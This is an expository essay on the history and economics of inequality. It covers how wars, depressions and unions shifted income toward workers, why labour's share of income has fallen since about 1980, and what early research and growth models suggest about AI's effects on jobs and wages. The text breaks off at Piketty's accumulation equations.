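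From about 1970, missiles and guided bombs could destroy a distant target without an army nearby. Soviet planners worried in the late 1970s that such weapons would defeat their plan to send a mass army across Europe. Onorato and colleagues find that the share of the population mobilised after 1970 fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level. They are less sure of this result, because great powers fought few wars in those years and nuclear weapons also made large wars less likely. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960, the United States in 1973, France in 2001 and Germany in 2011.

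Mass armies have not disappeared entirely. Sweden brought back conscription in 2017 and Latvia in 2024. In January 2025 Ukraine's president said the country's armed forces numbered 880,000, more than 2% of the population. Ukraine was still short of infantry, despite using drones on a huge scale. Guided weapons seem to have reduced the need for soldiers most in countries that could choose to fight from a distance. Weapons that need no operator might reduce it in other countries too.

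The fairness and bargaining arguments both imply that high taxes on the rich are unlikely without mass armies. If few people fight, the rich owe them no special compensation, and the poor have little to bargain with because the state needs few soldiers. Scheve and Stasavage therefore do not expect the high taxes of the mid-twentieth century to return. Hemel is less sure, because voters might one day find another argument for such taxes convincing.

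### Votes in return for service

Governments also granted political rights in return for military service. Von Knebel summarises research by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, who see the vote as a solution to a commitment problem like the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Conscripts who can vote are better able to hold a government to its wartime promises after the war.

Some laws explicitly tied the vote to military service. In 1912 Italy gave the vote to men over 21 who could read or had done military service. Other men had to wait until they were 30. Canada's government, facing an election over conscription in 1917, gave the vote to the wives, mothers, sisters and daughters of soldiers, and took it away from many immigrants born in enemy countries. Britain's 1918 reform let men who had served in the war vote at 19 and barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

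The British reform also had a practical cause. Voters had to have lived at the same address for a year, so a soldier could lose his vote by going to France. Once Parliament had to rewrite the rules for soldiers, it was hard to defend leaving out the many men who had never qualified to vote.

Military service was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning the vote. New Zealand gave the vote to all adults in 1893 without a major war. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, but from 1849 to 1918 it weighted votes in state elections by the tax people paid, so that in 1908 the richest 4% of voters had as much say as the poorest 82%. Japan conscripted men from 1873 but did not let all men vote until 1925. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and most of those from the South still could not vote when they came home. Britain's 1918 voting law left out women under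 30, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories.

In most of these cases, the people who served without gaining the vote had no party that needed their support, or faced a government that could safely ignore them. Military service gave people a strong claim to the vote, but someone in power still had to benefit from granting it.

### War without levelling, and levelling without war

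War alone does not make societies more equal. The great powers spent well over half of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries at war, and inequality did not fall as it did after 1914. Britain introduced an income tax of 10% in 1799 to fund its wars against revolutionary France and then Napoleon, but Parliament abolished it in 1816, the year after Waterloo. In the American Civil War, a Northerner could avoid the draft for $300, and the top rate of income tax was 10%. The South did become more equal, but that was because emancipation deprived slave owners of the people they had claimed as property, not because of taxes or soldiers' demands. The world wars were different because states conscripted a large part of the population and the rich could no longer openly buy their way out.

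Levelling also happened in peacetime. Iacono cites studies finding that inequality fell in Finland between 1850 and 1900 and in Norway between 1892 and 1914. Both falls were much smaller than those that followed in the rest of Europe, but they are hard to attribute to war.

Sweden is the most important test of the link between mass armies and taxes on the rich, because it fought in neither world war, yet its richest 1% still lost well over half of their share of the country's wealth. The Social Democrats took office in 1932, before the Second World War, and in 1947 they raised taxes on high incomes and large fortunes and added a tax on estates. Scheidel argues that wartime taxes prepared the way for the Swedish welfare state. Iacono answers that the strong Scandinavian unions grew mainly out of conditions at home.

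Sweden was neutral in the Second World War but still mobilised on a large scale. After Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940, Sweden called up more than 300,000 men, about 5% of its population. Scheve and Stasavage used a threshold of 2% to define mass mobilisation, although few of the Swedish men ever had to fight. Swedish workers could therefore make a similar claim to British workers. But Sweden had been becoming more equal since before 1940, and it mobilised far fewer men in the First World War. Sweden shows that a country could become about as equal as its neighbours without wartime destruction or mass death in battle.

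The wars explain why taxes on the rich rose so suddenly, and why they rose most in democracies that conscripted, much better than they explain why those taxes lasted. The United States cut its top rate from 73% in 1921 to 25% in 1925, and the rich soon recovered their share of income. After 1945 it kept the top rate above 80% until 1963, and the rich did not recover their share for decades. Both times the country had just won a world war with a conscript army, but by 1945 it had also been through the Great Depression, and about a third of its non-farm workers belonged to unions.

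## How depressions changed the position of workers and unions

In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and about 3 million belonged to a union. By 1945 unions claimed about 14 million members. This growth began in the worst slump in the country's history, even though high unemployment normally leaves workers with little bargaining power. Most depressions have done much less for labour, and Germany's ended with the government abolishing independent unions.

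### Why a slump can help or hurt workers

In a slump, workers have worse alternatives to their current jobs and are easier to replace. Strikes also cost employers less. A car company with thousands of unsold cars may even save money if a strike closes its factory for a month.

Owners also lose money in depressions. American share prices fell by nearly 90% between 1929 and 1932. Wages fell too, but so did prices, and workers who kept their jobs and hours could often buy more than before. Income inequality can therefore fall while many workers go hungry, so a fall in inequality does not prove that labour has gained power.

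A slump can also turn voters against the government. They may elect politicians who support workers, or politicians who blame unions for the crisis.

### What usually happens to inequality after a crisis

*Economic crises and Inequality* (Atkinson and Morelli, 2011) studied 25 countries between 1911 and 2010. It compared inequality at the end of each crisis with its average level three to five years later, ignoring small changes and leaving out the world wars. It usually defined a collapse in consumption or output as a fall of at least 10% per person.

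| Type of crisis | Number | Inequality rose afterwards | Inequality fell | Little change | Too little usable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis | 72 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 43 |
| Collapse in consumption | 100 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 76 |
| Collapse in output | 101 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 73 |

Scheidel uses the same study in *The Great Leveler*, but reports that inequality fell after only three banking crises and rose after seven. His figures count only changes of direction, for example when inequality had been steady before a crisis and rose after it. On either count, inequality rose after banking crises more often than it fell. The gap is small, though, and the comparison leaves out most of the crises. The method also misses any fall in inequality during the slump itself.

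Banking crises matter even less in more recent data. Rübsam and Schneider (2020), in *Casino Capitalism*, found that banking crises had no clear effect on inequality in rich countries between 1970 and 2016, whereas currency crises made incomes less equal. They suggest that the rich can move their money before a currency falls, while workers have to pay more for imports. This explanation does not fit their measure very well, because they used inequality in take-home pay, which excludes income from investments.

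Government policy can limit the rise in inequality after a crisis. After the Nordic banking crises of the early 1990s, the Gini coefficient of income from work and savings rose by 0.06 to 0.07 in Sweden and Finland. The Gini coefficient of income after taxes and benefits rose by only about 0.02.

The Great Depression reduced inequality more than most crises, but not everywhere. In the United States, the top 1%'s share of income fell from 19.6% in 1928 to 15.3% in 1931. It also fell in France and the Netherlands. In Australia it fell from 11.9% to 9.3%, then regained about half of that loss by the late 1930s. The top 1%'s share was stable in Germany, Finland and South Africa, and rose in Canada and Denmark. Scheidel concludes that economic crises do not normally reduce inequality by themselves.

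### American unions in the 1930s

The Depression weakened American unions at first. They had about 5 million members in 1920 but had lost many of them before the crash. Employers could sack workers for joining a union, and unemployment made those workers easy to replace.

A 1933 law recognised workers' right to organise but did little to enforce it. The next year, dockers in San Francisco and lorry drivers in Minneapolis won major strikes. But a strike by about 400,000 textile workers collapsed after three weeks, and many mills refused to take the strikers back.

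In July 1935 Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act after the senator who wrote it. The Act protected most private-sector workers who joined a union or went on strike. It also set up a board to hold workplace elections, and required employers to bargain with any union that a majority of workers chose. It left out farm and domestic workers, and therefore many Black workers in the South.

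Scholars disagree about why Congress passed the Act. Michael Goldfield argues that politicians feared more strikes and the growth of radical movements. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold give more weight to the Democrats' election victories, especially in 1934. The strikes gave Congress more reason to act, but the textile workers' defeat suggests that strikes alone would not have been enough.

Many companies, including General Motors (GM), ignored the Act because they expected the Supreme Court to overturn it. On 30 December 1936, workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside factories that made bodies for GM's cars and refused to leave. In an ordinary strike, GM could have hired unemployed people to replace them. It could not do this while strikers occupied the factories, and a few thousand people stopped most of its production.

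The strikers also needed the government not to evict them. A judge ordered them out, but Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, refused to have soldiers remove them. Unions had helped to elect him. GM recognised the union after 44 days. US Steel recognised its workers' union in March without a strike, and the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act in April. About 400,000 American workers took part in sit-down strikes that year.

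The Flint strike took place during a partial recovery. Unemployment had fallen to about 17%, and GM was selling about as many cars as in 1929, so a stoppage was expensive. A new recession began later in 1937, and unions found it harder to grow. Several smaller steel companies defeated a strike that summer, after Chicago police killed ten demonstrators.

### How much unions reduced inequality

Unions' own membership figures for these years are unreliable because rival federations exaggerated their size. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) instead used about 980,000 responses to more than 500 surveys, mostly Gallup polls, that recorded whether anyone in a household belonged to a union.

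Between 1937 and 1940 the share of households with a union member fluctuated between 11% and 15%, with almost no overall growth. It roughly doubled during the Second World War and peaked in the early 1950s. The war helped unions grow because the government wanted uninterrupted production. Union leaders promised not to strike, and the National War Labor Board let unions enrol new workers automatically at companies with defence contracts.

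Union households had incomes 10 to 20% higher than similar non-union households. This advantage hardly changed over eight decades, but the makeup of union membership did. From the 1940s to the 1960s, union households were less educated than others and more likely to be non-white, so the extra pay went to people who would otherwise have earned less. Assuming unions affected only their members' pay, Farber and colleagues estimate that they explain about 24% of the fall in the Gini coefficient between 1936 and 1968. Their other methods give figures from 14% to 35%.

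These estimates could mislead if whatever made a state more equal also made it easier to form unions. Farber and colleagues therefore compared states by how much federal policy affected them. They measured how many people in each state joined unions through Wagner Act elections and large strikes for union recognition in 1935–38, and how much defence work the state received in 1940–45. States with more of either gained more union members and generally became more equal.

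With the two measures combined, an increase of 10 percentage points in union membership reduced the top tenth's share of income by 6.2 points and raised the labour share by 3.3 points. The Korean War provides a check, because defence money went to much the same states but the government did not require contractors to accept unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed more in the states that received the most money.

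The evidence is weaker for the Wagner Act than for the wartime policy. On its own, the Wagner Act measure implies a fall of 2.9 points in the top tenth's share, but the true effect could be zero. The measure also depends partly on how hard workers in each state organised. States that scored highly on the two measures had seen more strikes since at least 1914, but most of those strikes had failed. Workers in these states had long wanted unions, and they succeeded once the government supported them.

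In the average state, the top tenth's share was slightly higher in 1938 than in 1929, then fell 5.6 points by 1947. But Overcoming Bias' *Why Inequality Fell Then Rose* reports that Vincent Geloso and three co-authors date half of the fall to the Depression. If they are right, investment losses probably caused much of that half, because the surveys show little growth in unions before 1941.

Scheidel attributes the growth of unions mainly to the world wars. Avi-Yonah and Avi-Yonah (2017), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, reply that American history shows inequality can fall peacefully, usually when both parties agree. The Wagner Act partly supports them because a peacetime Congress passed it, but union membership grew fastest during the Second World War.

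### Germany and France in the same depression

German workers were much better organised than American workers when the Depression began. They already had unemployment insurance, and the state often settled pay disputes in their favour. In December 1931 the government cut wages by emergency decree. By early 1932 more than 6 million Germans were registered as unemployed, and over 40% of union members had no job. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932.

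In 1920, German unions defeated a military coup with a general strike. When the national government removed the elected government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, in July 1932, union leaders decided against another general strike. They doubted it could succeed when so many people needed work. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 2 May, his stormtroopers occupied union offices and arrested the leaders, and the Nazis' German Labour Front took over the unions' property. Government officials then set wages.

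Unemployment in Germany had almost disappeared by 1938, but workers did not recover their power. They needed an official work book to change jobs, as French workers had in the nineteenth century. When employers began to offer higher wages to attract scarce workers, the government authorised officials to set maximum wages, much as England had done after the Black Death.

France was closer to the American case. A left-wing alliance won the election of May 1936, and nearly 2 million people went on strike, many of them occupying their workplaces. Employers agreed to raise wages by 7 to 15% and recognise unions, and parliament passed a 40-hour week and two weeks' paid holiday. Rising prices soon cancelled out much of the pay increase. In November 1938 a less sympathetic government relaxed the 40-hour week and defeated a general strike against the change, but workers kept their paid holidays.

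Organised workers therefore gained from the Depression where governments turned their demands into law, and kept those gains only while governments enforced them. The American law lasted long enough for wartime demand to give unions millions of new members.

### The years after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 did little for American workers' bargaining power. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and the Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress, as they had in 1935. Unions wanted a law that would let workers form a union by signing cards instead of holding an election. The bill never reached a vote in the Senate, and union membership continued to decline.

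The rich recovered sooner than most households. According to Scheidel, the highest earners had regained their lost share of income within four years. Share prices passed their 2007 peak in 2013, without adjusting for inflation, but the median household's real income did not return to its 2007 level until about 2016. The median family's wealth was then still about 30% lower than in 2007. Rübsam and Schneider cite research by Moritz Kuhn, Moritz Schularick and Ulrike Steins that helps to explain the difference. Middle-class families had most of their wealth in houses, whose prices collapsed, while the rich owned more shares, which recovered quickly.

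Governments had also learned from the 1930s. They rescued banks and cut interest rates, which prevented a deeper slump but also helped owners of shares. Benefits and other government payments made up 15.7% of Americans' personal income in 2009, up from 1.4% in 1929. Unemployed people were less desperate as a result, which may have reduced the pressure for new labour laws. Unions were also weaker than in 1945, although they had been just as weak in 1933.

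### If the lost jobs do not come back

American workers made their breakthrough when employers needed them again. GM settled because customers were waiting for cars that it could not build without its factory workers. If AI caused a slump by replacing workers, companies might recover without rehiring them. Profits and share prices could rise throughout the slump, so owners would not share the losses as they did after 1929.

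A law like the Wagner Act would do little for people in that position, because the right to bargain helps only workers whose employer wants their work. Dismissed workers could still occupy an automated factory or a data centre, but the company would not need them back, so it could wait for the police to remove them. The outcome would depend almost entirely on the government.

Some Americans without jobs gained from the Depression. In 1934 and 1935 millions of older people supported a campaign by Francis Townsend, a retired doctor, for a pension of $200 a month. Congress rejected his plan but passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, which created unemployment insurance and smaller old-age pensions. Historians disagree about how much the campaign mattered, but its supporters put pressure on Congress through their votes, since most of them had no jobs and could not strike.

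## What labour has lost since about 1980, and what AI has added so far

American unions had lost most of the gains they made in the 1930s and 1940s before employers began using AI chatbots. About 20% of employees belonged to a union in 1983. By 2024 only about 10% did, including just 6% of those at private companies. Labour's share of income has fallen too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest figure since records began in 1947.

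Most of that fall came before AI could have caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, found that labour's share of American income that year was already at its lowest since the Great Depression.

### How far the labour share has fallen

The official American measure of labour's share of income covers businesses outside farming. Workers received 63.9% of these businesses' income in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information, and about 53% in mid-2026. Conversable Economist (2024), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, describes how the share fell in the early 1980s and early 1990s and recovered both times, then fell after 2000 and stayed down.

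The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that labour's share had lost about 8 of the 11 percentage points by 2017. The index fell another 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is nearly one percentage point of the share. That is about twice the average yearly loss since 2000, though a single year can easily be unusual.

The best-known international study is by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who collected figures for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. The labour share fell in 42 of them, and companies' payments to labour fell from about 64% to 59% of their output worldwide. Figures from the International Labour Organization show a smaller fall in labour's share of world income, from 53.9% in 2004 to 52.4% in 2024.

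But labour's share may not have fallen in all rich countries. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, found that the average labour share in Japan and ten European countries rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of years, since labour's share in several European countries had peaked around 1980, and partly from what researchers count as income from work.

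### Self-employment, housing and depreciation

The Bureau estimates how much of self-employed people's income is pay by assuming that they earn the same hourly pay as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that this kind of assumption accounted for about a third of the fall in labour's published share of American income.

An alternative measure counts only employees' income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees received 49.6% of all American income in the third quarter of 2026. They will probably receive less than half for 2026 as a whole, for the first time since 1929. But this measure also falls when employees leave companies to work for themselves.

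Housing also complicates the figures. Statisticians count rent as income from capital, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, so expensive housing lowers the labour share even if employers change nothing. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that, after subtracting depreciation, housing accounted for the entire rise in capital's share in large rich economies since 1948. When Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later corrected the international figures for housing and self-employment, the labour share looked fairly stable in most large rich economies, with the United States as the main exception. The Bureau's figure already leaves out owner-occupied homes, so those homes can't explain the American fall.

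Depreciation is the value equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Suppose the bakery switches to computerised ovens that need replacing twice as often, and sells a little more bread.

| | Old ovens | Computerised ovens |
|---|---|---|
| Income before depreciation | £100,000 | £110,000 |
| Staff pay | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| Depreciation | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Owner's profit | £20,000 | £20,000 |
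| Labour share before depreciation | 70% | 64% |
| Labour share after depreciation | 78% | 78% |

The staff and the owner earn the same as before, but the usual measure of the labour share has fallen by 6 points. Something similar has happened across the economy as companies have bought more computers and software, which lose value faster than buildings. Part of the fall in the Bureau's figure therefore reflects what companies spend on replacing equipment. Long historical series usually subtract depreciation, which also helps to explain why Waldenström's figure for the American labour share is as high as 80%.

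These corrections make the American fall smaller, but they don't remove it. The evidence for a fall across the rich world is much weaker.

### Automation, dominant firms, trade and weaker unions

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute labour's losses to a change in the balance between automation and new tasks. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced American demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, by their estimates, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Over thirty years, that difference adds up to a reduction of about 10% in the demand for labour.

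They infer these numbers mainly from changes in each industry's labour share, so a company that cut pay after defeating its union could look as if it had automated. Their research on industrial robots is more direct. They compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that one extra robot per thousand workers reduced wages by about 0.4%. The country added only about one robot per thousand workers in that period, so robots alone explain little of the fall.

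Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the worldwide fall in labour's share of income to cheaper machinery, especially computers. Cheaper machinery lowers labour's share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman put it at about 1.25, but Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States. At that value, cheaper machinery would by itself have raised labour's share slightly.

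In 2020, David Autor and four other economists instead attributed the fall in labour's share of income to customers moving to very successful firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales. Suppose independent bakeries pay 70% of their income to staff, and a chain that pays 40% takes half of their business. The labour share of the whole trade falls to 55%, although no bakery has changed the share it pays. In the average American retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to 30% between 1982 and 2012.

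Manufacturing fits this explanation well. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that the sector's labour share fell from 62% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the labour share of the typical factory rose by 3 points. The fall came from the growth of a minority of factories that paid little of their income to labour. These factories may have grown because they automated more than their competitors, in which case the two explanations partly overlap.

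Elsby and his colleagues give the largest estimate for trade. They calculated that imports could explain 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in the American payroll share over about 25 years, because the share fell more in industries that faced more foreign competition. Marginal Revolution's *The decline in labor’s share of national income* (2024) quotes an objection that trade should have raised labour's share in exporting countries such as China, where it also fell. But moving work abroad can lower labour's share in both countries. Assembling televisions, for example, takes a lot of labour by American standards but may take a lot of machinery by Chinese standards.

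Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers think labour's share fell because workers lost bargaining power. In 2020 they estimated how much more people earned than similar workers elsewhere because they belonged to a union, worked for a large company or worked in a high-paying industry. This extra pay fell from 12% of the net output of non-financial companies in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, which is enough to explain the whole fall in those companies' labour share. They argue that workers' weaker bargaining power also explains why unemployment could fall so low in the 2010s without causing inflation. If companies had instead gained more power over their customers, they would probably have restricted output and hired fewer people.

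The estimates for these causes add up to far more than the whole fall, so they must overlap. A manufacturer that could move to China or buy robots can offer its union less, even if it does neither. Researchers could count the resulting pay cut under trade, automation or bargaining power. Manufacturing also had many of the robots, imports and union members, which makes it hard to separate the causes by comparing industries.

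The timing makes it less likely that weaker unions alone caused the fall in the labour share. Union membership in private companies had been shrinking since the 1950s, but most of the fall in the labour share came after 2000, when Chinese imports surged and large firms were growing quickly. Weaker unions probably made it easier for employers to keep the gains from other changes.

### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

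The strongest evidence that people have lost jobs to AI is about workers at the start of their careers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to employment of people the same age in less exposed ones.

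Pay hardly changed, and older people in the occupations exposed to AI mostly kept their jobs. Job losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

The 13% figure adjusts for anything that affected all of a company's staff equally, such as poor sales. But companies in trouble may stop hiring junior programmers first, with or without AI, and the figure doesn't adjust for that. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and job advertisements for programmers began to fall that spring, months before ChatGPT appeared.

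In another 2025 study, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and identified firms that had advertised for people to build AI into their operations. Within a year and a half, junior employment at these firms fell by a little under a tenth relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing those they had. However, the firms that chose to adopt AI may have been planning to employ fewer juniors anyway.

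Freelancers have no permanent job to protect them, so AI might affect them sooner. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes research by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou on an online marketplace for freelance work. People whose work AI could imitate, such as writers and designers, lost jobs and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and several image generators, even if they had a strong record with past clients.

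AI can also make inexperienced workers much better at their jobs. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, which Marciniak also describes, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, and the least experienced agents improved most. But if the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer agents to solve them.

### Studies that find little effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their first results, from spring 2025, ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on either. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time, but very little of that saving led to higher pay.

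In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It had changed only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. This method would miss AI's effect on a group as small as young programmers.

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no clear rise in unemployment among people in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found tentative signs, however, that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in those occupations about 14% less often than before. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but the pattern is similar to that in the payroll records.

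Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in February 2026 that wages in computer systems design, one of the industries most exposed to AI, had grown more than twice as fast as the American average since autumn 2022, while employment there fell by about 5%. He suggests that AI can replace textbook knowledge but makes experience more valuable. However, average pay also rises when a company hires fewer beginners, so these figures don't prove that anyone got a larger raise.

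The 2026 figures for the whole American economy are consistent with AI having had little or no effect. Hiring Lab (2026) reports that business output rose by 1.7% in the second quarter while hours worked rose by only 0.3%, and lists AI as one possible reason. Productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is close to the average since 1947. There is no wave of dismissals either, and in early December International Business Times reported that new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest for decades.

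Workers received little of that productivity growth. If output per hour rose by 2.1% and labour's share of output fell by 1.6%, hourly pay rose by only about 0.5%, adjusted for the prices of what workers produced. Labour's share is falling quickly even though dismissals are low.

### Krugman's argument about investment

The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that AI is reducing the demand for labour because data centres take money away from investments that would employ far more people. This effect has little to do with what AI can do. He expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling wages, but not mass unemployment. He sets out the arithmetic in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), using estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh.

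1. A large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running.
2. The average American worker has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets to work with. In the rest of the economy, the same $8.2 billion would therefore support more than 10,000 jobs.
3. The largest technology companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres by the end of 2032. That capital will employ about 10 million fewer people than it would have elsewhere.

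Those 10 million people would mostly find other jobs, but they would have less equipment to work with and more competition for each job, so employers could pay them less.

The argument depends on data centres replacing other investment instead of adding to it. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), Krugman says heavy spending on AI has pushed up interest rates, making houses, offices and factories more expensive to build. Since the start of 2023, American investment in technology has risen as a share of national output while other investment has fallen. The technology boom of the 1990s did not have this effect, because money from abroad paid for much of it.

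Krugman was less worried in June 2026, when he wrote *Technology, Capital and Skills*. By October he had changed his mind, partly because of how much companies were spending. Ricardo, whose own change of mind about machinery opens the essay, reasoned similarly in 1821 that an employer who puts his money into building a machine has less left to pay workers.

The 10 million figure is very rough. An average of $700,000 per worker seems to include houses, which employ almost nobody once they are built. If data centres mainly displace housing, the lasting loss of jobs would be much smaller, but rents would rise. The estimate also assumes that every dollar for data centres comes out of other American investment. If foreign lenders supplied a third of the money, the loss would fall by about a third.

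This process is separate from AI doing people's jobs. Companies building data centres would compete with manufacturers for money even if the data centres never ran a useful program, and the pressure on interest rates would ease if the building stopped. AI that could do a programmer's job would keep reducing demand for programmers after the building boom ended.

The studies of exposed occupations can't test Krugman's argument because they measure only the difference between groups such as programmers and bricklayers. A shortage of investment that held down everyone's wages would affect both.

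### What AI can do at work, and why pay has changed so little

The research organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour on a different set of tasks, mostly software. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

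The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. However, plausible errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that models do much worse when people assess the whole result than when a computer checks it automatically. For example, a program can pass every automatic test and still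 be too badly organised to maintain.

This helps explain why AI has affected pay so little. An employer can rarely rely on a system that fails half the time, so someone has to check its work, and experienced staff are usually best at that. Most jobs also include tasks such as calming an angry customer or deciding what to work on next. Companies need time to reorganise, too. American factories began using electric power in the 1880s, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings around electric motors.

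Pay is also slow to reflect a loss of bargaining power. Employers rarely cut the wages of people they already employ, and the payroll and CV studies both suggest that employers first responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners. Company wage figures do not include the people who were never hired.

The research is also behind the technology. The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the payroll study in July 2025, when the best models could handle software tasks of about two hours at most.

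## When AI would lower wages and when only labour's share

So far, AI does only part of most people's jobs. Economists have to use models of the whole economy to work out what would happen to pay if AI could do nearly everything. Their results range from wages that rise forever to wages too low to buy food, and most of the difference comes from what each model assumes will stay scarce.

### How labour's share can fall while wages rise

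A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from its capital and labour. In one widely used version, the elasticity of substitution is constant, so capital replaces labour equally easily however much of each there is:

*Y* = *A* × [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and the symbols have these meanings:

- *Y* is output, which is also total income.
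- *K* is the amount of capital, and *L* is the amount of labour.
- *A* is the level of technology. Doubling it doubles what the same capital and labour produce.
- *a* is the capital weight, a number between 0 and 1 that rises when machines take over tasks.
- ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. The wage also equals labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker.

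Suppose the capital weight is 0.3, and capital, labour and technology all start at 1. Output is then 1, and workers receive 70% of it. The table shows what happens if capital grows tenfold and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Wage | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (before capital grows) | 1.00 | 70% | 0.70 | |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 96% | 1.31 | +88% |
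| 2 | 2.72 | 42% | 1.15 | +65% |
| Infinite | 3.70 | 19% | 0.70 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so workers get nearly all the income. If it is 2, the machines' owners get most of the income, but output grows so much that the wage still rises by about 65%. Even if machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding more of them leaves the wage unchanged.

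More capital therefore never lowers the wage in this formula, but automation can lower it by raising the capital weight. If the weight doubles to 0.6 while capital stays at 1, the wage falls from 0.70 to 0.40. If capital also grows tenfold and the elasticity is 2, the wage instead rises from 0.70 to 0.92, but labour's share falls to 17%.

Autor and Kausik prove a more general version of this result. In a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If labour's actual share is above that level, automation that reduces it will raise wages. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

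The estimates are much less convincing than the proof. They depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which is positive because Autor and Kausik count capital in dollars. If they counted it in thousands of dollars, the logarithm would be negative for the United States, and a falling labour share would appear to reduce wages. Autor and Kausik also point out that their result does not apply if labour's share falls because companies have gained market power, in which case wages fall.

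*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Wages fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. Over a wide range below that level, wages rise while labour's share falls. But the existing estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that can run without people.

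### Piketty's theory of accumulation

Thomas Piketty's prediction that capital's share of income will rise depends on an elasticity above 1. He starts from two equations.

1. Capital's share of income equals the return on capital multiplied by the amount of capital, measured in years of national income.
2. In the long run, the amount of capital in years of income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate.

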